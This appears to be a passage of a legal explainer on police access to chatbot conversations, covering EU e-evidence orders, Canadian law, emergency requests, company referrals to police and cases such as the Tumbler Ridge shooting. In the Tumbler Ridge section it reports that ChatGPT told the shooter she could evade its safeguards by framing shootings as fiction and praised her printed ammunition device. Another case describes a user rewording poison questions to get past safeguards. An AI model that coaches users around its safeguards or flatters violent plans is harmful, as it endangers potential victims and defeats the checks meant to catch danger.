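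| User and police are in | Company | Main route to the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI US | Warrant |
| Britain | OpenAI US | Order under the CLOUD Act agreement |
| Canada | OpenAI US | Treaty request |
| France | OpenAI Ireland | European Production Order |
| Switzerland | OpenAI Ireland | Treaty request |

Denmark belongs to the EU but has not joined the Regulation that created European Production Orders, so its police need a treaty request as well.

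American police can still use a warrant to get French users' records if OpenAI's US company controls the records held by its Irish company. The CLOUD Act requires American companies to hand over data they control wherever it is stored, which ended a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. But under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a foreign court's order for personal data is recognized only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty. To keep European records out of reach of American warrants, a developer would have to stop its American staff from opening European accounts, which is difficult if one safety team reviews flagged chats from everywhere.

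### The EU e-Evidence Regulation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on European Production Orders and European Preservation Orders for Electronic Evidence* (2023) removed the foreign government from most of these exchanges inside the EU. Since August 18, 2026, a judge or prosecutor in one member state has been able to send a binding order directly to a company in another. Authorities had begun sending these orders by late September, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026), although many countries were late in adopting the accompanying national laws. Only 11 had adopted theirs by July 24, according to HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today* (2026).

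The Regulation applies to companies that offer certain online services in the EU, wherever their servers are, including foreign companies with many users there. Each must name an office or a legal representative in the EU to receive orders. The safeguards depend on the kind of data, according to the full text on the legal site Lexaris.

| Data | Who must issue or approve the order | For which crimes |
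|---|---|---|
| Name, contact and payment details; internet addresses wanted only to identify a user | A judge or a prosecutor | Any |
| Other traffic data, such as login times | A judge | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and some listed offences |
| Content | A judge | The same |

The listed offences include terrorism, online child abuse and hacking. Login times get more protection than in the United States, where police can obtain them with a subpoena.

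A company has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. An authority that needs more time to prepare its request can send a European Preservation Order, which requires the company to keep the data for 60 days. The authority can extend this by 30 days. Companies do not have to decrypt data or store more than usual in case an order arrives, and a company that lawfully deleted the data before receiving an order is excused from producing it.

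The power to refuse belongs mainly to the authorities of the country where the company receives its orders. For OpenAI Ireland, that is Ireland's new Director of Criminal Justice International Cooperation. An authority that wants content or traffic data must normally notify the Director, who has ten days to refuse on one of four grounds:

- Irish legal privileges, immunities or press-freedom rules protect the data.
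- In exceptional cases, disclosure would be a manifest breach of a fundamental right.
- It would lead to a second prosecution for the same offence.
- The conduct is not a crime in Ireland, unless it falls into a listed category of serious offences.

The privilege ground will seldom help ordinary chatbot users, because the law gives a conversation with a chatbot none of the protection that the same words have in a doctor's or lawyer's office (Christakis, 2026, *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*).

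The notice rule also has a large exception. The issuing authority need not notify Ireland if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the crime took place in its own country and that the user lives there. Only the company then has a chance to spot a problem before the data leaves, and it has less information than the Director would, because its copy of the order omits the summary of the case and the reasons why the data is necessary.

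A company can still report that an order is incomplete, impossible to carry out, or in conflict with press freedom or the law of a non-EU country. If it does not comply, the issuing authority can ask Ireland to enforce the order. Fines can reach 2 percent of worldwide turnover, but the Regulation allows them only if the company still refuses after the Director has upheld the order.

Ireland expects its companies to receive more than 300,000 orders a year, according to the Irish parliament's briefing *International cooperation on electronic evidence in criminal proceedings* (2026). That is about 1,200 every working day. The Director's office expects to have 150 staff by 2028, and the Irish Examiner's *New EU laws require Ireland to hand over electronic evidence* reports worries about its resources. Many orders will need no Irish review, and Ireland will have at most ten days to review each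 of the others.

### Does the Regulation cover chatbots?

Lawmakers finished the Regulation in 2023, and it does not mention chatbots. It covers telephone, messaging and domain-name companies. It also covers online services that let users communicate with each other, and services that store or process data for users where storage is a "defining component". It does not cover a service that lets people communicate only with the provider, unless the service meets the storage test.

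Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) lists AI chatbots among the covered services, but describes the storage test as unclear and says each service needs its own assessment. Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package*, another law firm's guide, lists online software as excluded if storage is not essential to it.

The Regulation probably covers the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude, because both store conversations by default. It would cover ChatGPT's group chats even without the storage test. It probably doesn't cover a shop's customer-service bot that keeps no record of conversations, or business access under zero retention, though neither would have much data to hand over. Robotaxi video is very unlikely to count, because data storage is not what passengers hire a taxi for.

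A developer that believes its service is not covered can argue this when Ireland tries to enforce an order. A large developer would be unwise to make this argument for the first time over an order in a murder case.

### Canada's orders and its stalled bill

Canadian police who have reasonable suspicion can use a preservation demand to make a company keep data, without asking a judge. The demand lasts 21 days for a Canadian offence and 90 days for a foreign one. An officer cannot repeat it, so police who need more time must ask a judge for a preservation order.

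Canadian police need a production order to get conversations. A judge must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or will commit an offence and that the records will provide evidence of it. Reasonable suspicion is enough for some technical data, such as routing information. Since the Supreme Court of Canada decided *R. v. Spencer* in 2014, police have also generally needed a judge's approval to learn the name behind an internet address.

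Canadian courts have disagreed about whether a production order can bind a company with no office in the country. British Columbia's appeal court held in 2018 that one could bind Craigslist, the American classified-ads site. The question affects chatbot logs because Canadian users, such as the Tumbler Ridge shooter, are customers of OpenAI's US company. Even if an order is valid in Canada, the company can object that American law forbids it to release the chats, and police would then have to request them through a treaty.

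In June 2025 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-2, which would have let police demand some basic information about a company's customers without a judge's approval. It would also have created an order for subscriber details, available on reasonable suspicion, and a procedure for judges to authorise requests to foreign companies. After strong opposition, the government moved the bill's border measures into a separate bill that October and left out the data-access powers. Parliament had not passed those powers by the end of 2025, but their status may have changed since.

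### A French case from start to finish

Suppose a woman in Lyon survives a poisoning on November 2, 2026, and the prosecutor suspects her husband, who uses ChatGPT. Because he lives in France, his account is with OpenAI Ireland.

On November 3 the prosecutor signs a preservation order herself, and OpenAI Ireland must freeze the account's data without undue delay. She could also demand the account holder's name and payment details without a judge. She needs a judge's approval to get the conversations, and on November 9 a judge approves an order covering September 1 to November 2. The order meets the three-year threshold for content because poisoning carries a much longer prison sentence.

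OpenAI Ireland receives the order on November 10 and has until November 20 to send the data. The prosecutor does not have to notify Ireland, because the crime took place in France and the husband lives there. If he lived in Belgium, she would have to notify Ireland, and OpenAI would hold the data until the Director cleared its release or the ten days ended.

OpenAI could object that its parent company is American and that US law forbids disclosure. It would have to object within the same ten days, and could not rely only on the data being stored in the United States. If the prosecutor's side stood by the order, a French court would decide whether US law applied and forbade disclosure. The court would then weigh the interests US law protects against the case's links to each country. OpenAI would very probably lose, because the crime, suspect and victim are French and the American statute may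 not cover chatbots.

The French authorities are responsible for informing the husband, and they may delay doing so. OpenAI also promises to notify its users, but the Regulation requires companies to keep orders confidential, and it is unclear how far that limits the promise.

Before August 2026, the same request would have gone through the two governments, because Ireland had opted out of the EU's earlier system for sharing evidence. With the average ten-month wait, the chats would have arrived in September 2027. Under its January 2026 policy, OpenAI still directed all police outside Ireland to government channels as a rule, but EU production orders have made that instruction out of date.

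### Demands from governments that prosecute dissent

A demand can be valid under local law and still be used to persecute someone. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information that helped identify Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed a government censorship instruction to a website abroad. He received a ten-year prison sentence. Yahoo said it had to follow Chinese law.

Except in emergencies, OpenAI promises to disclose data only under legal process "consistent with international human rights laws, principles, and norms". It does not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, but it does in Thailand, where insulting the king can bring 15 years in prison, and in Turkey, where insulting the president is a crime. A Thai or Turkish order to identify the author of a satirical poem should not meet OpenAI's condition, even if the order is formally valid.

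To apply the condition, staff need to know which offence the police are investigating and what the user allegedly did. A developer should refuse if the government will not tell them, or if the alleged conduct is peaceful criticism, worship, protest or journalism. It should be as strict about names as about conversations. Voluntary disclosure is most dangerous for names, because a secret police force often wants only the name behind an anonymous account. The developer should also decline to preserve the data, because the Stored Communications Act requires preservation only when an American agency requests it.

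Charges of fraud or terrorism are harder to judge, because governments bring them against critics as well as real fraudsters and terrorists. Refusing every request would abandon the victims of real crimes. The developer can insist on a treaty request or letters rogatory, so that an American or Irish court examines the evidence. This adds months, but the delay is justified when the company cannot tell whether the suspect is a thief or an opposition candidate.

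A government can retaliate against a company that refuses its requests by blocking the service or arresting local employees. In 2021 Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition voting app after the authorities reportedly threatened to prosecute their staff in Russia. A developer should therefore decide whether it would refuse a country's requests before it opens an office there, and keep user data and employees who can access it out of countries where it expects to refuse.

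Inside the EU, a company policy cannot override a valid order, because the system relies on trust between member states. Germany, for example, punishes some insults against politicians with up to three years in prison, just long enough to allow an order for content. If the user lives in Germany, Ireland receives no notice. Under the preamble, an enforcing authority may refuse an order meant to punish someone for political opinions, but the Irish Director can refuse only orders that reach her office.

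A developer with serious doubts can give the German authority its reasons in writing, preserve the data, and wait for Germany to ask Ireland to enforce the order. The Director may then refuse if a manifest breach of a fundamental right is apparent from the order itself. The company cannot raise that ground in its own formal objections, so refusal on that ground depends on the Director noticing the breach. A developer should do this only in rare cases, because it would delay a justified investigation of an ordinary crime by weeks.

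## Giving police information without a court order

Police can obtain a user's data without legal process in two ways. In an emergency disclosure, an officer asks for information that might save someone's life, and the company agrees to provide it. In a referral, the company finds something alarming in its own records and tells the police without being asked, as Waymo did about the teenagers in San Mateo. The main danger in an emergency request is that the officer is an impostor, while a company that makes referrals may misjudge its user.

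### Emergency requests

Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act lets a provider give a customer's communications to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires it to do so without delay. A similar exception covers non-content records. The provider's belief need not turn out to be correct, and the provider may always refuse.

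OpenAI asks the officer to describe the emergency, explain why there is no time to get legal process, and specify which categories of records are needed and for what period. The officer must also explain how the data would help avert the danger, and this condition excludes the most requests. If a man is in custody for killing his wife, his chats may be good evidence, but they can no longer save her, so police need a warrant. If he has also hidden their child and won't say where, a request for the same chats might qualify. Anthropic makes an exception for emergencies that may result in "imminent physical harm or death", where prompt disclosure may avert the harm.

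OpenAI usually requires a police request to identify the account unambiguously, but its list of conditions for emergency requests doesn't include this. The omission makes sense because police looking for a kidnapper may have only a phone number, but it means staff have to find the right account quickly.

Criminals have exploited this exception by posing as police. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customers' home addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses to hackers who sent forged emergency requests in 2021. The hackers typically broke into a real police email account, or bought access to one, and claimed that somebody would die unless the company identified a user at once. Some used the data to harass or sexually extort their victims. In November 2024 the FBI warned companies that criminals were still using stolen government email accounts to send forged requests.

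The fraud works because an emergency request doesn't need a judge's signature, which the company could otherwise check. The best remaining check is a phone call to the agency. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, few enough for a senior employee to check every one by phone.

Staff can also limit the damage from a successful fraud by releasing only what the emergency requires. Someone trying to find a suicidal teenager needs a name, an address and recent login locations, not two years of conversations. Afterwards, the company can ask the officer for a warrant or a court's approval. A real officer can provide this, so if it never arrives, the request was probably fraudulent. California requires its own police to seek a judge's approval within three court days of an emergency disclosure.

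### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides whether to refer a user to the police. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, scan conversations for signs of danger. Trained staff then review the flagged conversation, the messages around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A smaller group of cases gets a deeper investigation, with the risk scored against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

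Banning a user and reporting one are separate decisions. OpenAI says most of its enforcement actions, including bans for violence, involve only the company and the user. The company is right to require more evidence for a report than for a ban, because a report may send armed officers to the user, which is more serious than losing access to a chatbot. However, a ban does not protect the person the user was threatening.

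OpenAI's wording has become firmer. In August 2025 it wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", in a passage that Al-Sibai quoted in the online magazine Futurism. The 2026 text drops "may" and no longer requires the harm to be serious or physical. It keeps "imminent" but adds that a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method or a time. OpenAI's reviewers can evidently call a risk imminent without knowing when the attack would happen, which is broader than the word's usual meaning.

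OpenAI handles threats of suicide separately from threats to others. It directs the user to crisis lines and, to respect the user's privacy, does not automatically involve the police, according to the CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress without showing them the conversation. The two kinds of threat cannot be separated when someone plans to kill others and then himself, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did.

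Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since July 2026, reportedly allows the company to disclose information if it has a "good faith belief" that disclosure is necessary. Users who read the policy learn that Anthropic may go to the police, but not what would lead it to do so. Anthropic's help page on government requests mentions imminent physical harm or death, but it covers cases where the government has asked first.

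American law permits referrals mainly through the same emergency exception, which applies only when the danger requires disclosure "without delay". That may be one reason that OpenAI keeps using the word "imminent". If the Act covers chatbots, a company that reports a user who might attack someone next year takes a legal risk, though it could argue that the user consented to disclosure by accepting its terms. Another part of section 2702 lets a provider give police content that it came across "inadvertently" and that appears to concern a crime, but a company that scans its users' chats on purpose would struggle to call the discovery inadvertent.

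The exception also covers only disclosures to American agencies, because the Act defines a governmental entity as a US federal, state or local agency. This probably explains why OpenAI's report on a Brazilian user, described below, went to the FBI first.

### Child sexual abuse material

Section 2258A of the US criminal code requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The Center reviews each report and passes it to the police. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to report.

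OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. The number of people involved is lower, because OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or image.

Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find but does not require them to search for it, and Congress had a constitutional reason not to require searches. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a company can search its own servers without a warrant and give the police what it finds. But a company that searches on the government's behalf can become the government's agent, and its search then needs a warrant just as a police search would. Courts generally ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the police or had its own purposes. Appeals courts have repeatedly held that email providers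 were not government agents, partly because the law required them to report but not to search.

When a company gives police records voluntarily, police may still need a warrant to examine anything the company did not. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one image in an email to known abuse material, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children opened the whole email, including three other attachments. A federal appeals court, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, held that the Center was acting for the government and that opening the email was a search. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court ruled against police who had opened images that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed. A chatbot company should therefore have a reviewer read every passage before sending it, so that police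 see only what the company has already seen.

The reporting duty applies to electronic communication services and remote computing services, the same two categories as in the Stored Communications Act. If a court decided that a chatbot was neither, its developer might have no duty to report this material, although it would still be free to do so.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the small town of Tumbler Ridge in northern British Columbia. She had been writing about gun violence. About a dozen employees took part in the review, according to 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police. O’Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, later told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning".

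Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it did not detect her.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and her younger brother at home. She then went to her former school and killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 before killing herself. OpenAI found her second account only after the authorities had released her name, and then gave it to the police.

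Mother Jones later reported that ChatGPT had told her she could get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical, and had called an ammunition device she had made on a 3D printer "super cute", according to The Canadian Press. She had told the chatbot that she was a minor with mental health problems.

O'Leary's letter of February 26 came two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers. She wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months before, and that it would report the June 2025 account if it found it now. So OpenAI either didn't review its old bans after loosening the criteria, or reviewed them and missed this one. The letter doesn't mention any review of past cases. A developer that changes its threshold should re-examine the users it recently banned for violence, since there are few of them and it already considered them dangerous.

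She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on the thresholds for automated flags. The direct contacts may help little if the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, because OpenAI could not send conversations through them. In the spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

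The lawsuits by survivors and bereaved families dispute OpenAI's account of the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that employees recommended telling the police and that the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on September 21, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled the employees and citing whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*). The province wants money for a replacement school, mental health care and other costs, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Its attorney general at the time, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share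 the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

The dispute over who made the decision matters for other developers. If reviewers were applying a strict rule, loosening it would fix the problem. If they judged correctly and executives overruled them to protect the company's image, changing the rule would do little, and the company should instead take the decision away from anyone responsible for its public relations.

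Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the killings. After the attack, police said they had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned. A report at the time of the ban in June 2025, eight months before the attack, would therefore have reached officers who had reason to take it seriously. Canadian police can seek a warrant to remove guns from a dangerous person without charging anyone. But the officers might also have visited, found nothing new and left.

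### Reports that led to arrests

The case of Darren Zhou in Florida shows the reporting process working as OpenAI intends. He wrote to ChatGPT about his ex-girlfriend for two months. He planned to wait for her in her gym's car park with flowers, and to shoot her and then himself if she refused to take him back. According to 爱范儿, the FBI passed the report to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office about six days before his arrest on May 29, 2026. Detectives compared the chats with his anonymous texts to her and decided the threat was credible. He admitted three charges, including stalking and making written threats to kill, which together carried up to 25 years in prison. The judge withheld a formal conviction and put him on probation, with an ankle monitor for the first two years.

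Zhou's lawyer pointed out that he had no criminal record and no gun. But Zhou was already harassing a woman who had repeatedly tried to block him, so the police had a crime to charge even if he never meant to shoot anyone. The process was also slow. Asia Business Daily reports that he threatened in March to kill her "by the end of this month." If so, the deadline had passed almost two months before his arrest.

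OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo who had told ChatGPT over nearly two months that he wanted to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. He also wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and the boy, and that the man had refused because a child was involved. The FBI passed the information to the Brazilian authorities, and state police arrested the farmer on June 19, 2026, three days after receiving the file. They believed he planned to kill his son by the next day, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which draws on the BBC.

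Officers found a rope tied in a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances. According to *ChatGPT mesajları sonrası OpenAI FBI'ı devreye soktu* (Küstür, 2026), they also say the man had researched poisons, including ricin, and had reworded his questions to get past ChatGPT's safeguards. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot and committed no crime. Brazilian law generally punishes attempts but not preparation, so investigators have been searching his phone for signs that he contacted a hired killer.

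A judge released him after 54 days because the investigation had taken too long, according to Manşet Haber's *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI'ı harekete geçirdi* (2026). By September nobody had charged him, but he had to wear an ankle monitor and stay away from his son and the boy's mother. The public evidence does not yet show whether the report saved a child or only led to a man being jailed for things he had typed.

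Police in Lee County, Florida, arrested a woman after an AI company reported her chatbot conversation. She had written that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's" office immediately, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Kresak, 2026). A threat to attack a named place immediately is easy to refer to police under any of the published rules. Her arrest does not prove that she meant it, since angry people say such things without intending to act.

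### Reports that went wrong

On April 3, 2026, a French tactical police unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg after the FBI alerted French authorities that he had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked a chatbot questions, according to Particle News' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg*. The man had a psychiatric history, and doctors admitted him to hospital against his will.

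It is hard to call this report a simple mistake, since the man may have needed care and the question was alarming. But sending a tactical unit is a dangerous way to get a psychiatric patient to a doctor. The people in California who read the chats could not know about his illness, and by the time the warning had passed through the FBI and a French reporting portal, officers had to plan for the worst.

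Companies' reports of suspected child abuse material can be wrong. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. Google's software flagged the photos, and Google reported him and closed his account. Based on the report, police obtained warrants for almost everything he had stored with Google, including his searches, location history, messages and files, and concluded that he had committed no crime. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google still refused to restore the account.

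### A thousand planners among a billion users

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, slightly more than the 900 million weekly ChatGPT users reported in Dawn's *US prosecutors say OpenAI firebomber was trying to kill boss Sam Altman*. In a given year, 1,000 of the chatbot's users discuss a real plan to kill or seriously injure someone. An automated system catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of everyone else. That produces 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users has a real plan.

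If human reviewers dismiss 99 percent of the false flags and mistakenly dismiss 20 percent of the true ones, the company reports 720 real planners and 1,000 innocent people, and misses 280 planners. At ten minutes a case, the review would take about 17,000 hours, roughly a year's work for ten people, which a large developer could easily afford.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Planners reported | Innocent people reported | Share of reports that are right |
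|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 720 | 1,000 | 42% |
| Software wrongly flags 0.1% of users | 720 | 10,000 | 7% |
| Only 100 real planners | 72 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Lenient reviewers, who dismiss 95% of false flags and 10% of true ones | 810 | 5,000 | 14% |
| Strict reviewers, who dismiss 99.9% of false flags and 40% of true ones | 540 | 100 | 84% |

If each user sends 1,000 messages a year, a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent of users requires software that wrongly flags no more than one message in ten million. If it wrongly flags one in a million, the second row applies, and the company needs about 100 reviewers instead of ten.

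Replacing the original reviewers with lenient ones catches 90 more planners but also reports 4,000 more innocent people, or about 44 for each extra planner. The original rule reported 1.4 innocent people for each planner caught. A company will want to report more people after a tragedy, but loosening its review this way sharply increases the number of innocent people reported for each additional planner caught.

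If only a tenth of the 720 would have gone through with murder and the police stop half of those, the reports prevent 36 attacks, and about 28 innocent people are reported for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that ratio if the innocent people got a polite visit from a local officer, but far fewer would if they faced an armed raid or 54 days in jail. The right threshold for reporting therefore depends as much on how police respond as on how accurate the software is.

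The calculation also overstates how well reviewers would do, because it assumes that most false flags are easy to recognise. Reviewers can quickly dismiss a novelist, a history student or someone who says they want to "kill" a colleague over a spreadsheet. The people still wrongly flagged after review will be those like the man in Strasbourg, whose messages look much like a planner's. Real planners who read the news can switch to an open-weight model on their own computers or claim to be writing fiction, so the detection rate may well fall below 90 percent.

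### Should the law require a warning?

American law lets an AI company report a threat of violence but does not require it to. The usual model for a stronger rule is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Many states adopted some version of the rule.

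A chatbot developer differs from a therapist in ways that weaken the comparison. A therapist has met the patient, can ask more questions and has perhaps 50 patients, while a developer may have a billion users. The developer reads text from a stranger who may be lying, joking or writing a screenplay, and it usually cannot warn the potential victim because it doesn't know who she is. However, the developer may have months of the person's unguarded thoughts in writing, which few therapists have.

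A legal duty to report threats to police would stop a company from weighing a stranger's life against its own reputation, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say OpenAI did. It would also bind smaller developers that have no written policy. The EU already has a similar duty. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This includes crimes that are likely to happen, even if they are not imminent. Whether a chatbot is a hosting service is unsettled, for much the same reasons that it is hard to classify under the EU's rules on electronic evidence.

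Canada began to consider such a duty after Tumbler Ridge, when Solomon was reported to be thinking of pressing AI companies to report more. *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (Geist, 2026) opposed regulating AI through the obvious choice, a lapsed bill on harmful online content. That bill excluded private messages, but chatbot conversations are mostly private. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, noted that regulating AI platforms would involve much more intimate material than social media posts. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a research group at McGill University, warns that simply making companies monitor and report private conversations would raise serious problems under Canada's Charter of Rights. It would rather regulate how companies design their chatbots. The Mother Jones reports support that view, since a chatbot that refuses to discuss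 how to evade its safeguards protects people even if nobody calls the police.

In June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). It would also impose a duty to act responsibly on chatbot companies. Safety advocate Wyatt Tessari L'Allié said the bill's effect would depend on how the details are worked out, according to insauga's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026).

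Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, thinks Canada could set a baseline for reports to police, but would have to draft it narrowly. She expects the baseline would not "differ very much" from the policy OpenAI says it already had, according to 620 CKRM, a Saskatchewan radio station. If she is right, such a baseline would not have required a report in June 2025.

A broad duty would also encourage companies to report too much, because a cautious lawyer will advise sending everything if the law punishes missed reports but not mistaken ones. Something similar has happened with reports of child abuse material. Researchers at Stanford found in 2024 that police could not keep up with these reports, and that many lacked the information officers needed to pick out the urgent ones. A legal duty to report threats would probably produce worse reports, because someone has to interpret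 what the writer meant, whereas reports of child abuse material often rest on an image that software has matched to a known file.

Any American statute would also have to avoid ordering companies to scan users' messages. Otherwise, defendants could argue that the scan was a government search without a warrant, and a judge might exclude the messages that led to the arrest. Congress could copy the law on child abuse material, with a duty to report what human reviewers have concluded, no duty to search, and protection for honest mistakes. A company could avoid the reporting duty by reviewing less. A duty to monitor does not seem worth having, but this narrower duty does, mainly because it would make it illegal for an executive to overrule reviewers who had already found a credible threat to someone's life.

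### What threshold the evidence supports

The evidence is a handful of cases, nearly all public because they ended in an arrest or a death. Nobody outside the companies can count how many warnings police dismissed or how many banned users never hurt anyone.

These cases weigh against making imminence a strict condition. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after her ban, and Zhou was still harassing his ex-girlfriend after his own deadline had apparently passed. A better condition is that a reviewer believes the user really intends to kill or seriously injure another person and can point to something concrete, such as an identifiable target, steps towards getting a weapon, a date, or a return to the same plan over several weeks. OpenAI is right that a dangerous user may never mention the target, the means and the timing, but a report with none of these and no sign of persistence would give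 the police little to check.

| Case | Target | Means | Timing | Result under this test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | His ex-girlfriend | A gun, which he did not own | End of the month; two months of messages | Report |
| Brazilian farmer | His son | A hired killer; possibly poison | By June 20; nearly two months of messages | Report |
| Lee County | The sheriff's office | A shooting | Immediately | Report by phone |
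| Strasbourg | An unnamed intelligence agent | Asked how to get a gun | None reported | Review further, then decide |

There is not yet enough information to judge the June 2025 decision by this test, though the logs that Judge Corley has ordered OpenAI to release may help. Some companies can keep flagged chats for years, so a reviewer who decides not to report one can reread it if the user returns.

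Canadian law offers a way to read "imminent" more loosely. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a threat of violence can override lawyer-client confidentiality if there is a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. The court defined an imminent threat as one that creates a sense of urgency, even if the attack would happen some time in the future, but said that a remark made in a fleeting fit of anger would usually not be enough. An American court might not read "without delay" so broadly, so a developer that reports a slower threat should record why waiting was unsafe.

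The lower a company's threshold for contacting the police, the more important it is to be honest with them about what it doesn't know. A referral should quote the messages that caused concern, include enough context to show whether the user was joking or ill, and say if there is no evidence of a weapon. It should not include the rest of the user's history, which police can request with a warrant. If the user seems ill and has no known weapon, the company can recommend a visit by officers trained in mental health crises. The police will make their own decision, but a referral like this might have led them to send a doctor first in Strasbourg.

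## Telling users, publishing figures and keeping trust

Police usually send their demands to the company. The user may then hear about a demand from the company or the police, or may never hear about it and so be unable to object.

### What a warning lets a user do

OpenAI promises to warn users before disclosing their data unless the law forbids a warning, it could put someone in danger, or it would be "counterproductive", for example because a thief has taken over the account and would see it. The company may also tell users about a preservation request, before disclosing anything. Anthropic says users have a right to know when a government requests their data, but makes exceptions for legal prohibitions and emergencies. Neither company states how long users get between the warning and the disclosure. Google gave Zachary McCoy, the cyclist whose bike-tracking app linked him to a burglary,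 seven days.

A user who learns of a subpoena can ask a court to quash it. John Recchio did this in a New York business dispute where he had no lawyer. His opponents had subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts he had used to write court filings, and for every prompt that mentioned them, their company or the case. In *Assini v Hayward*, Judge Rhonda Fischer (2026) denied one of his two applications because he had not proved that he served the papers correctly. She granted the other, and OpenAI did not have to produce anything.

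Recchio was a party to the lawsuit, and parties normally receive a copy of such a subpoena. A suspect does not receive a copy of a grand jury subpoena or warrant served on OpenAI, so the company's message may be the suspect's only warning.

Warning a user about a police request helps less when police have a warrant than when they have a subpoena. With a warrant, a judge has already approved the search, and a suspect normally has to wait for the trial to challenge it, although a lawyer who knows about it can ask prosecutors to avoid legally protected conversations. With a subpoena, usually no judge has reviewed the request, and the account may belong to a witness or a stranger.

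### Gag orders and late notice

Warning a suspect can also do harm. The company can preserve its own copy of the chats first, but it can't stop the suspect from wiping a phone, leaving the country or threatening a witness. Section 2705(b) of the Stored Communications Act therefore lets a judge forbid a provider from telling anyone about a warrant, subpoena or court order. The judge must have reason to believe that telling someone would lead to one of those results, endanger a person, or otherwise seriously jeopardise the investigation. Prosecutors can use that last ground in many ordinary cases.

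The Act sets no maximum length for a secrecy order. When Microsoft sued the government over these orders in 2016, it counted 2,576 federal ones in 18 months, 1,752 of them with no end date. In 2017 the Justice Department told prosecutors that they should generally ask for a year or less, and Microsoft dropped the case. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit, in the sealed case mentioned earlier, faulted an order that let prosecutors extend secrecy to later subpoenas that no judge had examined.

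A detective's request to keep a demand secret has no legal force unless a judge has ordered secrecy. Under OpenAI's policy, staff who receive a warrant with such a request should still warn the user, unless they have their own reason to think someone would be in danger. They can tell the detective first, which gives him time to ask a judge for an order.

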